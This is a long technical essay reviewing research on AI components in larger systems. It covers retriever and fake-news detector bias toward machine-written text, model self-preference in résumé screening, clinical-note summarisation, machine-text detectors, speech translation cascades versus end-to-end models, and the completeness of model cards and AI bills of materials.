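Training a retriever requires both relevant and irrelevant passages. Huang and colleagues trained some retrievers using only irrelevant passages that were the right answer to some other query, so that predictability no longer distinguished relevant passages from irrelevant ones. The average score was −0.023, compared with −0.109 when the irrelevant passages were difficult ones from the whole collection. But the retrievers trained on other queries' answers were also less accurate at search. Changing the irrelevant passages also changes how hard the training is, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the labels.

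Another correction needs no retraining. If v is a passage's embedding and n is the average direction from human to machine text, scaled to length 1, the corrected embedding is

v′ = v − ⟨v, n⟩ n,

which removes the part of v that lies along n. The researchers estimated n from 1,100 pairs of passages in other datasets. On five test datasets, the correction left 10% of the average bias in one retriever and 48% to 67% in the other four. It also reduced the bias in 23 of 25 tests with passages by a different language model. The method is cheap, but someone must first suspect the problem and collect pairs of human and machine text.

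### Fake-news classifiers

A classifier can also be biased against machine-written text. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, trained ten detectors on human-written true and fake articles and on fake articles by ChatGPT. On celebrity news, one detector, RoBERTa-large, recognised 99.9% of the machine-written fakes and 78% of the human-written ones. When ChatGPT paraphrased true articles, RoBERTa-large classified only 24% of them correctly, compared with 81% of true articles by people. The other nine detectors classified between 31% and 58% of the paraphrased articles correctly.

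Every machine-written article in the training data was fake, so a model could classify all of them correctly by their machine style alone. When Su and colleagues added machine-paraphrased true articles to the training data, RoBERTa-large's accuracy on such articles rose to 91%. It also recognised 84% of human-written fake articles, up from 78%.

Detectors without that shortcut may make a different error. *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (Das and Dodge, 2025) tested 17 detectors on COVID-19 news before and after three language models paraphrased it. All 17 did worse on the paraphrased versions. A BERT-based detector's F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.930 to between 0.877 and 0.922. On a second dataset, which grades truthfulness on six levels, results were mixed, and every detector did poorly even on the original text.

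Das and Dodge conclude that paraphrasing helps fake news escape detection. But their scores combine results for true and fake items, so they do not show whether more fakes passed as true or more true items looked fake. Paraphrasing also sometimes changed a text's sentiment even when its meaning was almost unchanged by a standard measure, so altered content may account for part of the drop in scores.

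### Job applications

In hiring, the applicant and the employer may both use a language model. For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés written by people before such models were common. They had several models write a new opening summary for each résumé, based on the rest of its text. They then had each model pick the stronger of its own summary and the human one.

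After the researchers adjusted for length, tone and other features of the writing, the larger models still chose their own summary far more often than the human-written one, by 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o had the 82-point gap, which means it chose its own summary about 91% of the time. The three models checked against human judges favoured their own summaries even when the judges thought the human version was better.

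Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations by having a model pick four finalists from five human-written résumés and five with summaries the model had written. Applicants who had used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. Xu and colleagues attribute the bias to models recognising their own writing, but that is probably not the full explanation, since GPT-4o chose summaries by another model, DeepSeek-V3, more often than its own.

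Telling the models to ignore who wrote the text reduced GPT-4o's bias from 82 to 61 points and Llama 3.3's from 79 to 30. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote reduced the biases to 30 and 23 points. But the small models may have had little bias because they chose almost at random, and random votes would dilute any preference, including a justified one. The study did not test whether the majority vote picked better candidates.

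The experiment shows what an employer would miss by testing a screener only on old résumés. It is not an example of a component leaving a stated range, because these were general-purpose models from 2024 that nobody had validated as résumé screeners.

### Clinical notes

Hospitals increasingly use language models both to draft notes and to summarise patients' records. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested how machine-written notes affect a model that reads them later. They took records of 300 hospital admissions from before such tools existed, inserted machine-written summaries of earlier notes, and had seven models write the discharge summary's account of the hospital stay.

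When the inserted summaries made up half of the record, another model rated the main reader's accuracy 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than with the same amount of copied human text. This modest effect is about half as large as the variation between repeated runs on the same record, but overlap with the doctors' own accounts fell for all seven readers. Rewording the copied human notes by machine made no measurable difference. Unlike in search, the harm came from the content of the machine-written notes, not their style.

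In a second experiment, the researchers added a diagnosis that the record did not support, phrased as a possibility. The main reader included it in its summary in 24.6% of cases when the diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. When it did, it almost always still called the diagnosis a possibility, and standard quality scores did not change detectably. A clinician who reviewed 24 cases judged only 14 of the added diagnoses to be unsupported. Seven of those 14 appeared in the summaries, and the clinician thought five of those would probably lead to unnecessary tests or changes in care.

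A reader that repeats a possible diagnosis is reporting the record accurately, so the error was introduced earlier. Both versions of each record contained machine-written text, so the experiment does not show that readers give more weight to machine-written text than to doctors' text. A doctor's unsupported guess might spread just as easily. Drafting software could make such guesses more common, and each summary that repeats one becomes part of the record for the next reader.

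### Filtering out machine text

An integrator could try to detect and filter out machine text before it reaches the component. This can work in a narrow setting. Zhong and colleagues trained detectors on essays that a known language model wrote in answer to the two GRE questions. The detectors were 91% to 99.7% accurate on unrevised essays by the same model.

Detectors do much worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. Shen, Wang and colleagues (*Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, 2026) trained a standard detector on nine kinds of text, such as news and product reviews, and tested it on a tenth, repeating this until each of the ten had been the test set. The detector gave 3,019 of 5,000 human texts from the unfamiliar kinds (60.4%) at least a 95% probability of being machine-written. At that rate, a filter with a 95% threshold would remove about 5,400 of 9,000 similar human documents.

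The detector still ranked most machine texts above most human ones, with an average AUROC of 0.934, but its threshold did not transfer, as with the sepsis scores at different hospitals. A threshold that wrongly flagged only 1% of human texts in each unfamiliar domain would catch 58.8% of machine texts on average, compared with 80.1% in a test on familiar domains. To find that threshold, an integrator needs texts from the new domain that are known to be human. The drop can be larger when moving to a different benchmark. At the same 1% false-alarm rate, a detector trained on academic peer reviews caught 99.9% of machine-written reviews but only 3.4% of the machine texts in the ten-domain collection.

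Shen and colleagues partly repaired the detector by adapting it with ten human and ten machine texts from each new domain and combining the adapted version with the original. The combined detector caught 69.0% of machine texts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Even a perfect detector would not show how the component should treat machine-written text. A true article is still true after a machine paraphrases it, and an applicant with a machine-written summary may be the best candidate. Developers can handle such inputs without excluding them by training and testing the component on machine-written text, as Su and colleagues did, though the evidence then covers only the language models used to produce that text. A hospital could also do without a detector by having its drafting software record which notes it wrote, but job applicants and publishers of fake news have little reason to label their text.

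## Does training a speech pipeline end to end remove the problem?

In a cascade, one component can give another inputs outside its validated range. Joint retraining fits the components to each other but still runs them in sequence. An end-to-end system replaces them with a single model trained to map the first input directly to the final output. Speech translation is a good test of whether this helps, because researchers have built both kinds of system for the same tasks since about 2016.

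In a speech cascade, a recogniser turns a recording into a transcript. A translator or language model works from the transcript, and a synthesiser may then turn the result into speech.

### What a cascade leaves out

Let x be the recording, t a possible transcript and y a translation or an answer. The probability of y given the recording is

p(y | x) = Σ_t p(t | x) p(y | t, x),

where the sum runs over all possible transcripts. Sperber and Paulik (2020), in *Speech Translation and the End-to-End Promise*, show how a simple cascade departs from this formula. It replaces p(y | t, x) with p(y | t), which means that the translator ignores the recording once it has a transcript. It also keeps only the most probable transcript, t̂, because there are far too many to sum over. This leaves p(y | t̂).

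Suppose someone says they cannot come to a meeting. The recogniser gives "I can come" a probability of 0.40, "I can't come" 0.35 and "I cannot come" 0.25. The last two mean the same thing, so summing over all three transcripts favours a negative translation by 0.60 to 0.40. But the cascade translates only the most probable transcript, "I can come", which doesn't show how uncertain the recogniser was.

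Ignoring the recording also loses prosody, which is the pitch, rhythm and emphasis of speech. In one of Sperber and Paulik's examples, "this is my niece, Lucy" may introduce Lucy or be addressed to her. The speaker's intonation shows which is meant, and the two meanings require different sentences in Japanese.

Training the two models on different data also creates a distribution shift for the translation model. It learns mostly from edited text with punctuation and complete sentences, but it receives hesitations, restarts and misheard words, sometimes with no punctuation. Misheard words are the worst of these, because even a perfect translation of "I can come" is wrong if the speaker said "I can't come".

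*MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2025 Simultaneous Speech Translation Translation task* (Iranzo-Sánchez et al., 2025) describes a cascade that translates English conference talks into German as the speaker talks. Its recogniser, Whisper, got 8.54% of words wrong. With correct and complete transcripts, the translator scored 43.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. In the live pipeline it scored 26.1. Adapting the translator to a live stream, partly by training it on sentences cut off in the middle, raised the live score to 32.0 but lowered its score on complete text by 1.6 points. Recognition errors account for only part of the remaining gap, since a live system also has to start translating before a sentence ends.

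The same team's system passed on only text that had stopped changing, but Whisper kept altering the punctuation and capitals of words it had already recognised, which caused long delays. The team solved this by ignoring punctuation and capitals when checking whether text had changed, and by treating words as equal if they differed by no more than two letters.

### Why stage accuracies do not simply multiply

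If a recogniser, a translator and a synthesiser are each right 95% of the time, multiplying their accuracies gives an estimate of 0.95³ = 85.7% for the whole chain. This assumes that any error in an early stage ruins the final output, and that each stage does as well on the previous stage's output as on its own test data. The estimate is too low if later stages can tolerate many errors, and too high if they do badly on unfamiliar input.

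Both happen in Jung and Choi (2026), *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*. They turned 1,500 written Korean questions into synthetic speech, added noise at seven levels and transcribed the results with Whisper. Four language models then answered each question using a text passage. The F1 score measures how much an answer overlaps with the correct one. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.82 on the original written questions.

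At a moderate noise level, Whisper got 6.9% of characters wrong. Multiplying the share it got right, 0.931, by 0.82 gives a predicted score of 0.76, but the model scored 0.80. At the loudest level, with half of the characters wrong, the predicted score is 0.41 and the actual score was 0.52. Many errors didn't lower the score because the rest of the question and the passage supplied enough information to answer correctly.

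But a single error can do more damage than its size suggests. Jung and Choi found 1,206 transcripts with exactly one wrong character. In a 20-character question, that is an accuracy of 95%, which predicts a score of 0.78, but the average score on these transcripts was 0.65. Many Korean words contain syllables that carry meaning on their own and are written as one character, so one wrong character can change the meaning of a question. For example, a question about the Qing dynasty became one about the "first dynasty". Some of these questions may have been harder than average, so the error probably does not explain the whole drop.

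A better language model did not recover what the recogniser had lost. At the loudest noise level, all four models scored between 63% and 71% of what they had scored on written questions, although two of them had more than four times as many parameters as the smallest.

### Repairs inside the cascade

Sperber and Paulik trace a long series of attempts to repair the cascade. Some insert artificial recognition errors into the translator's training text to prepare it for bad input. Others restore punctuation in the transcript, divide it into sentences and remove hesitations. These repairs reduce the mismatch between spoken and written language, but the translator still cannot detect the error when it receives a plausible but wrong sentence.

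Another approach passes on more than one transcript. The simplest version is a list of the recogniser's best guesses. A lattice stores many more guesses compactly, as a network of alternative words. In the invented example, a translator that received all three transcripts with their probabilities could choose the negative sentence. According to Sperber and Paulik, lattices help most with recordings that are hard to hear, which makes sense because alternatives add little when the best transcript is already correct.

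Language models have made further variants possible. *LLMs and Speech* (2026) describes systems in which a language model writes a corrected transcript from the recogniser's list. *DirectSpeech2LLM* (2026) describes LegoSLM, which gives the language model a blend of the numerical representations of possible words, weighted by the recogniser's probabilities, instead of a definite text. LegoSLM's developers fine-tuned the language model to process these blends.

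The easiest repair is to warn the language model. Jung and Choi added a sentence to the prompt saying that the question came from a speech recogniser and might contain errors. The warning did not identify which words were wrong. It raised one model's average F1 score in noise by 0.6 points out of 100 and lowered the scores of the other three, one of them by 3.7 points.

None of these methods gives the second model access to the recording, so intonation is still lost.

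### Cascades and speech language models compared

Most recent end-to-end systems are speech language models, in which an audio encoder converts sound into a form a language model can process directly. *The Effectiveness of Speech Modality Integration into LLMs* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) compares six of them with twelve cascades and four older direct translation models. Its test suite, Hearing to Translate, has 16 benchmarks covering 13 language pairs and nine conditions, such as noise, accents, stuttering and long recordings.

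The table gives selected scores on a version of xCOMET, a learned measure that rates translations up to 100 without a reference translation. Papi and colleagues note that people agree with a two-point difference about 90% of the time. The first two systems are cascades that use Aya as their language model, and the others are speech language models.

| System | Clean, from English | Clean, into English | Accented, from English | Accented, into English | YouTube clips, from English |
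|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper + Aya | 93.2 | 92.6 | 86.6 | 85.2 | 66.2 |
| Seamless + Aya | 93.2 | 91.1 | 91.7 | 86.3 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 94.4 | 93.5 | 88.5 | 88.0 | 66.3 |
| Voxtral | 94.7 | 91.8 | 87.8 | 85.6 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 82.2 | 80.6 | 80.9 | 73.9 | 38.0 |

Papi and colleagues conclude that cascades are the most reliable choice overall. That is true of the two groups as a whole, because four of the six speech language models did much worse than good cascades. But the two best models, Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral, matched or beat those cascades on most of these tests. Human raters scored a small sample of translations, giving a leading cascade an average of 81.7 out of 100 and Voxtral 80.4.

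Scores often differ more within each group than between the groups. The two cascades in the table score the same on clean English speech but are 30 points apart on the YouTube clips. These clips have background noise and last 30 to 50 seconds. Seamless does not natively support long recordings, so length may matter as much as noise.

In a separate test with added noise, babble from other voices lowered every system's score by at least 38%. Five of the six speech language models were at least as robust as the cascades. The cascades' recognisers often made up text when they could not make out the words, and the language model, which could not check the recording, repeated or elaborated on the invented text. On regional varieties of Mandarin, the cascades scored 32% to 49% lower than on the standard variety, compared with 18% lower for Voxtral and 20% lower for Qwen3-Omni.

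The systems in these comparisons differ in their language models as well as in how they handle speech, so either difference could affect the scores. Papi and colleagues therefore also built cascades around Qwen3, the language model inside Qwen3-Omni. Qwen3-Omni beat all of these cascades on five of seven tests, but never by more than 1.4 points over the best one. End-to-end training seems to have helped a little here, but it required additional training.

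### Do speech models transcribe internally?

An end-to-end model might still work much like a cascade inside. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, proposed that this should happen whenever the transcript contains everything the task needs. If A is the audio, T the transcript and Y the correct answer, the condition is

I(A; Y | T) ≈ 0,

which means that the audio reveals almost nothing more about the answer to someone who already has the transcript. Sorting news items by topic meets this condition, but recognising sarcasm often does not.

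Billa paired Whisper with the same language model that each of three speech models contains, and compared their answers case by case. The measure was Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases in which two systems agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

One of the models, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its matching cascade. Their agreement (κ) was 0.93 on news topics, 0.78 on common-sense questions and 0.75 on whether a film review was positive. When both got a news topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In 81% of these shared errors the transcription was correct, so the language model caused the error. Qwen2-Audio was less similar to its cascade, with κ between 0.54 and 0.85, so end-to-end models don't always behave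 like their cascades, even on tasks where the transcript is enough.

Billa also used the logit lens to look for transcripts inside the models. This method applies a language model's final word-predicting step to its intermediate results. In Ultravox's last layer, 34% of the word fragments the method produced appeared in the true transcript. When Billa gave this text to a separate copy of the language model, the copy's answers on news topics agreed closely with Ultravox's (κ = 0.94). On film reviews they barely agreed (0.14), probably because the text often lacked small words such as "not".

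In another experiment, Billa removed the directions in the models' internal representations that predicted text. Accuracy fell to almost zero on every task, while removing random directions reduced it much less on news topics. This is weaker evidence of an internal transcript than it looks, because guessing gets about half of the film reviews right, so near-zero accuracy suggests that the models could no longer produce a usable answer.

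Noise reversed some of the rankings. On clean recordings of film reviews, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was 2.0 points more accurate than a Whisper cascade. When background babble was as loud as the speaker, Gemini was 5.6 points less accurate than the cascade. Billa credits the cascade's robustness to noise to Whisper's training on 680,000 hours of varied audio.

The models in this study are old or small by the standards of late 2026. Gemini 2.0 Flash has had several successors, and the other three have between 5.6 and 8.4 billion parameters. Jung and Choi tested a somewhat newer model, Qwen2.5-Omni, against a cascade with nearly the same language model. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 0.85 on clean Korean questions and 0.63 at the loudest noise level, compared with 0.81 and 0.52 for the cascade. Part of this lead is unrelated to transcription, because the cascade's language model scored only 0.82 with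 perfect text. But the lead grew from 0.04 on clean speech to 0.11 at the loudest noise level, which suggests that direct access to the audio helped.

The age of the models cannot fully explain the disagreement about noise. Billa and Papi and colleagues both tested Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal, but the two models withstood noise at least as well as cascades only in the study by Papi and colleagues. The tasks may matter more. A few recognisable words are often enough to classify a text, but a translation needs nearly all of them, so invented words harm translation more.

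### Where end-to-end models win

In 2026, end-to-end models have done well on languages that standard recognisers handle poorly. *NaijaS2ST* (Maltais, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) recorded more than 40 hours of speech in each of four Nigerian languages and tested translation to and from English. On SSA-COMET, a measure designed for African languages, a cascade of a multilingual recogniser and the translator NLLB scored 54.1 from Hausa, 42.9 from Igbo and 50.6 from Yorùbá. SeamlessM4T, an end-to-end model fine-tuned separately for each language, scored 54.9, 52.4 and 60.3. Gemini 3.1, with a few examples in its prompt, scored 69.4, 56.2 and 65.9.

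The comparison favours SeamlessM4T because Maltais and colleagues fine-tuned it on the new recordings but did not fine-tune the cascade's models. Without fine-tuning, SeamlessM4T scored 14.6 from Hausa, a language it does not support. The order changed when the output had to be spoken English. Bilingual listeners gave the cascade an average of 66 out of 100 and an end-to-end version of SeamlessM4T 31. The highest average, 88, went to a chain of two models, Gemini 3.1 followed by a separate synthesiser.

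In *Ti-Audio*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a speech language model on about 460 hours of Tibetan in three main dialects. It scored 22.05 BLEU, against 21.32 for the best cascade, which combined a Tibetan recogniser with Gemini 3 Flash. The cascade was slightly better on one of the dialects, and the paper gives no error margin for the result. The cascade's recogniser also got 27% of words wrong, while Ti-Audio gets only 14% wrong when transcribing. A cascade with Ti-Audio as its recogniser would have been a fairer comparison, and might well have scored higher than Ti-Audio alone.

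### Training data, prosody and noise

The availability of training data explains much of this split. A cascade can learn from large, separate collections of transcribed speech and translated text, but a purely end-to-end model needs recordings paired with translations, which are scarce. Sperber and Paulik point out that most developers therefore also train end-to-end models on transcription and translation data, which can bring back the cascade's problems. For instance, a model that learns mainly from transcripts gets little training in using intonation. For Hausa and Tibetan, training on speech in the right language mattered more than the number of models in the system.

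Cascades are similarly limited by their weakest part. In *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models*, Koudounas, Futami and colleagues (2026) tested 1,248 combinations of system and language and found that no design was best at everything. One cascade of three models matched end-to-end models when translating French and Italian into English, but did much worse from English into Hindi and Korean, for which speech synthesisers have less training data. In medical conversations between English and Chinese, listeners preferred the cascade in 70% of cases and Qwen3-Omni in 17%. Koudounas and colleagues credit the cascade's dedicated translator for this result, though the sample was only 40 clips.

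Prosody should be the end-to-end models' clearest advantage, but so far they make little use of it. Having the recording doesn't help a model unless training rewards it for using it. Billa found that measures of pitch and loudness were still present in the last layers of two models, yet removing them hardly affected Ultravox's recognition of emotion or sarcasm. A cascade correctly named the emotion in dialogue from a television series 52% of the time, compared with 30% to 44% for the three smaller speech models. Gemini did no better than the cascade on emotion but detected sarcasm more often (68% compared with 60%). Papi and colleagues also found that most speech language models translated emotional speech less well than cascades.

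Performance in noise depends on the speech encoder, the task and the kind of noise, so neither design is generally safer. An integrator would have to test both with recordings from the intended setting.

### Limits that remain without the interface

End-to-end training removes the interface between recogniser and translator, so a translator trained on edited text no longer receives raw transcripts, and nobody can update the recogniser without the translator's owner knowing. The limits on the audio input remain. Street noise, an unfamiliar dialect or an unsupported language can still take the model outside its validated range. Voxtral and Qwen2-Audio both build on Whisper's encoder, so some of their limits come from Whisper.

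End-to-end training can make such a limit harder to find. When Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash Tibetan recordings to translate, it scored only 2.81 BLEU. It scored 25.99 with correct written transcripts and 21.32 with the Tibetan recogniser's imperfect ones. Since Gemini translates written Tibetan far better, the fault lies in its handling of Tibetan speech, and one remedy is to have the recogniser transcribe the speech first. An integrator with only the end-to-end result would know that the system failed but not why, and could not fix it by replacing one part.

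A transcript also lets people check individual cases. A clinic could compare the transcript of a conversation with the translation to see whether a sentence was missing. In Papi and colleagues' human-rated sample, Voxtral left something out ten times and the cascade six times, too few to show a real difference. Many end-to-end systems can produce a transcript on request, but nothing guarantees that the translation was based on it.

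## What do model cards and datasheets say about a model's range?

An integrator needs to know which recordings the supplier tested a speech system on, whatever the system's design. The Ariane inquiry wanted suppliers to write such limits into a "declaration of limitation". Since 2018, machine-learning researchers have proposed several standard documents that could serve the same purpose. Developers now publish one of them, the model card, with many of the models they share.

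### Data statements, datasheets and model cards

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements in 2018 for collections of text and speech. A data statement describes the collection, including the dialect, the speakers' backgrounds, the situation in which they spoke or wrote, and who added the labels. An integrator could compare it with the product's users and notice that a dialect is missing.

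Datasheets for datasets, proposed by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, apply to any kind of data. The name comes from electronics, where manufacturers publish measurements of a component's performance under different test conditions. *Documentation Practices of Artificial Intelligence* (Arnold, Yesilbas and colleagues, 2024) describes the datasheet as a standard questionnaire about what a dataset contains, how its creators collected it and who maintains it. One question is whether there are obvious tasks for which nobody should use the data. The datasheet describes data, not a model, so it contains no performance figures like those in an electronic datasheet.

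*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card, a record of one or two pages with nine sections, several of which bear on a model's range. The section on intended use includes out-of-scope uses, an idea taken from warning labels on food and toys. One sample entry is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", where a token is a word or part of a word. Another restricts a classifier to black-and-white images and refers readers to a different one for colour. Limits like these are as definite as Ariane's 16-bit limit, since a program can count tokens or detect colour before it calls the model.

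Most limits are less definite, and the "factors" section of a model card is meant for them. Factors include groups of people, instruments such as cameras and microphones, and surroundings such as poor light. The developers list the relevant factors, which they expect to affect performance, and the evaluation factors, which they tested, and explain any difference between the two lists. An integrator can therefore see which conditions the developers expected to matter but did not test. The card also gives results for each evaluation factor and for combinations of them.

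Mitchell and colleagues ask for less detail about training data, because it may be confidential. If it is, they want at least the basic distribution of groups in the data.

### A card for a smile detector

Mitchell and colleagues filled in a model card for a neural network that classifies people in photographs as smiling or not smiling.

| What an integrator needs to know | What the card contains |
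|---|---|
| Intended uses | Adding cartoon smiles to photographs, describing pictures to blind people, finding smiling photographs; mainly for younger audiences |
| Unsuitable uses | Detecting emotions |
| Training and test data | Separate parts of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs |
| Relevant factors | Gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting, humidity |
| Evaluation factors | Gender and age, with two categories each |
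| Results | Four error rates for each group, with margins of error, at a threshold of 0.5 |

Suppose a company wants to build this detector into a doorbell camera. The card shows that the developers thought eight factors were relevant but tested two, leaving out lighting and camera type. According to its caveats, a better test set would have labels for skin type, camera and surroundings. The company would know that it had no separate evidence about dim light, so it would be better informed than Ariane's integrator was about the horizontal bias.

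For the factors that the developers did test, the card is quite useful. The company can weight each group's error rates by its own mix of visitors, as an integrator could with the day and night images in the invented vehicle classifier. It can even correct for how often people smile. The card includes the false discovery rate, which is the share of "smiling" answers that are wrong, and this was much higher for older men than for other groups. Like the predictive value of a sepsis alert, the false discovery rate depends on the base rate, here the share p of people in the group who are smiling. The card doesn't list p, but it follows from the false positive rate a, the false negative rate b and the false discovery rate d:

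p / (1 − p) = a(1 − d) / (d(1 − b)).

To take invented figures, if a model card listed a smile detector's false positive rate as 5%, its false negative rate as 10% and its false discovery rate (the share of its smile detections that are wrong) as 10%, then one third of the faces in the test set were smiling. At a front door where only one visitor in ten smiles, the same detector would have a false discovery rate of 33%.

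No such calculation is possible for lighting, because the card does not give the share of test photographs taken in dim light or the error rate on them. The card also leaves some conclusions to the reader. It omits the advice in Mitchell and colleagues' article that it may be unwise to use the detector on a diverse audience.

The second example in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" is a card for Perspective API's toxicity classifier, which rates how likely people are to find a comment offensive. The training data included comments from online forums such as Wikipedia's. The test data were artificial sentences that researchers made by inserting terms such as "gay" into templates. According to the card, these sentences covered only a small set of very specific comments, so the validated range was much narrower than the intended one. The classifier's first version did badly on several of these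 terms and its fifth did much better, so a card is reliable only for the version it describes.

### How complete are published cards?

The format's inventors wrote both of these cards. Most other public cards are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Researchers disagree widely about how complete those cards are.

*Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) examined the cards of the 500 most downloaded models that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. Four annotators checked each card for 39 items from the hosting site's template and found nothing about out-of-scope use for 99% of the models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 cards for various kinds of model and found out-of-scope uses listed in roughly 60% of them.

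The scoring rules explain only part of this difference. Mamirov and colleagues counted a superficial mention as present, which raised their figure. But Kadasi and colleagues were also lenient, marking information as partly available if it was in the wrong section or in a paper that the card linked to.

Sampling probably matters more. Among the "500 most downloaded" models, the top 100 accounted for more than 99.99% of all downloads in this category, so hardly anyone used the other 400. Mamirov and colleagues do not explain how they chose their 100 cards, but more than 90% of those cards described the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, which suggests that this group was much better documented than the 500.

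A third sample supports this explanation. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) selected 48 English cards of at least 1,000 words from the site's 1,000 most popular models, with no more than one card per organisation. Of these, 29 (also 60%) stated out-of-scope uses. The two samples with detailed figures compare as follows, although their templates differ slightly.

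| Information missing from the card | 500 sentiment models (Kadasi and colleagues) | 48 long cards (Toma and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended or direct use | 85% | 0% |
| Out-of-scope use | 99% | 40% |
| Training data | 68% | 6% |
| Limitations or caveats | 96% | 6% |

An integrator who picks a well-known model with a long card therefore has a reasonable chance of finding some limits on its use, while the chance for an obscure model is close to zero. But only 21 of the 48 long cards named the factors that the developers had tested, which is the information closest to a validated range.

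Larger counts give similar results. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) cites an analysis of 32,111 cards, which found that fewer than half of all models had a card and that developers rarely filled in the section on limitations. But *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found cards for 99.6% of the 500 most downloaded open-weight models, and safety information in 75.2%. Much of that information was general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without the conditions under which this happens. An integrator can't do much with such a warning, because it applies equally to every input.

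*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten model cards and three earlier studies of model cards against 26 guidelines on ethical AI. Only two of the guidelines call for an explanation of which factors influence a model's accuracy, and such explanations were rare in practice. Developers could therefore follow most of these guidelines closely and still leave out the model's range.

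Some cards omit even more basic information, such as what the model's outputs mean. Kadasi and colleagues could not tell which output meant positive and which meant negative for 23% of the sentiment models, because those models returned only labels such as "LABEL_0".

Kadasi and colleagues also conclude that about 88% of developers overstated their models' performance, but their evidence does not support this. Almost none of the cards described the test data, so the researchers ran the models on other datasets and found that about 88% of those with a reported score did worse there. On a new set of 1,000 Reddit comments, the average F1 score was 0.41, compared with a reported average of 0.74. A drop like this is to be expected when models are tested on a different distribution, even if every reported score was correct. The annotators also agreed only moderately about the Reddit comments, which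 would lower any model's score. The developers' real failing was publishing scores without stating the input distribution each one applied to.

### A zero for intended use

Reading model cards by hand is slow, so some organisations want the same information in a machine-readable form, such as an AI bill of materials. This is an inventory of what went into a model, such as its datasets, licence and base model. It extends the component lists that security teams already use for ordinary software.

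In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated AI bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. They used a tool from OWASP, a software-security non-profit, that extracts information from each model's card and files. The tool found datasets for 39% of the models, technical limitations for 17%, and an intended use for none.

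That zero is almost certainly an error by the tool. All 48 of the long cards that Toma and colleagues examined state an intended use. These cards belong to some of the most popular models on the site, so most of them were probably among the 97,940. If all 48 were, they alone would have produced a figure of 0.05%. Even in the poorly documented sample of sentiment models, about 15% of the cards had some information on direct use. The tool also reported that no model had evaluation metrics, although Mamirov and colleagues found them in more than 90% of their cards.

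Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear. They checked 100 inventories by hand, but against the tool's own score reports rather than the original cards, so the check could not reveal information the tool had missed. OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025) describes automated extraction as something the project is still improving. The 17% figure for limitations may therefore be too low.

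An inventory can also look more complete than it is. The tool scores each inventory out of 100, and the average was 54. None scored below 46.6, because every inventory gets points for items such as a serial number and the version of the file format. Descriptions appeared in 99.99% of the inventories, but only 211 of the 97,940 contained more than placeholder text. An integrator should not treat a respectable score as evidence about a model's range, or a blank field as evidence that the supplier stated nothing.

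### Why the records stay thin

Good documentation takes work that brings the supplier little direct reward. Mamirov and colleagues point out that engineers, safety specialists and communications staff must coordinate to produce it, and that detailed disclosure can reveal trade secrets. Developers also face several competing formats, and few readers can check whether a card is complete or correct. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers do not measure their effects. Arnold and colleagues reviewed 39 proposals for documenting AI and found that people must fill in 78% of the formats by hand.

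Disclosing a model's limits can also put a supplier at a disadvantage. If the supplier of the invented vehicle classifier published its accuracy at night, a buyer might prefer an equally flawed product whose supplier advertised only the overall figure. Kadasi and colleagues found that better documented models had more downloads, with a correlation of about 0.6, so documentation may bring some reward. But developers may also take more care documenting models that are already popular. Chae and colleagues found no such relationship among 500 popular models, which they scored by counting safety-related keywords.

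Suppliers also do not know how others will use their models. A developer who uploads a general image classifier cannot foresee every camera, climate and purpose, and may have no labelled data for the ones they do foresee. Mitchell and colleagues mention skin type, which is relevant to face detection but not labelled in most test sets.

A supplier can't list every unsuitable use, but it should be able to report the tested conditions. It ran the tests and can at least describe the data, even if nobody labelled it for every factor. A short statement that all test photographs came from one make of camera would help an integrator more than a long list of forbidden purposes.

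### Generated cards

A language model could write the cards if writing is the obstacle. Toma and colleagues had one write new cards for their 48 models from the associated papers, configuration files and other material. Two other language models then checked each section against the files it cited, and a third settled disagreements. This check found no errors in 26 of the cards and typically one incorrect section out of about 30 in each of the other 22.

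One of the errors was in the generated card for a version of Whisper, the speech recogniser in many of the cascades described earlier. The card stated that the model takes sound divided into 80 frequency bands, which is the number in the associated paper, but the configuration file for this version specifies 128. An integrator who followed the card would prepare the sound incorrectly. A human author could make the same mistake, since the sources disagree.

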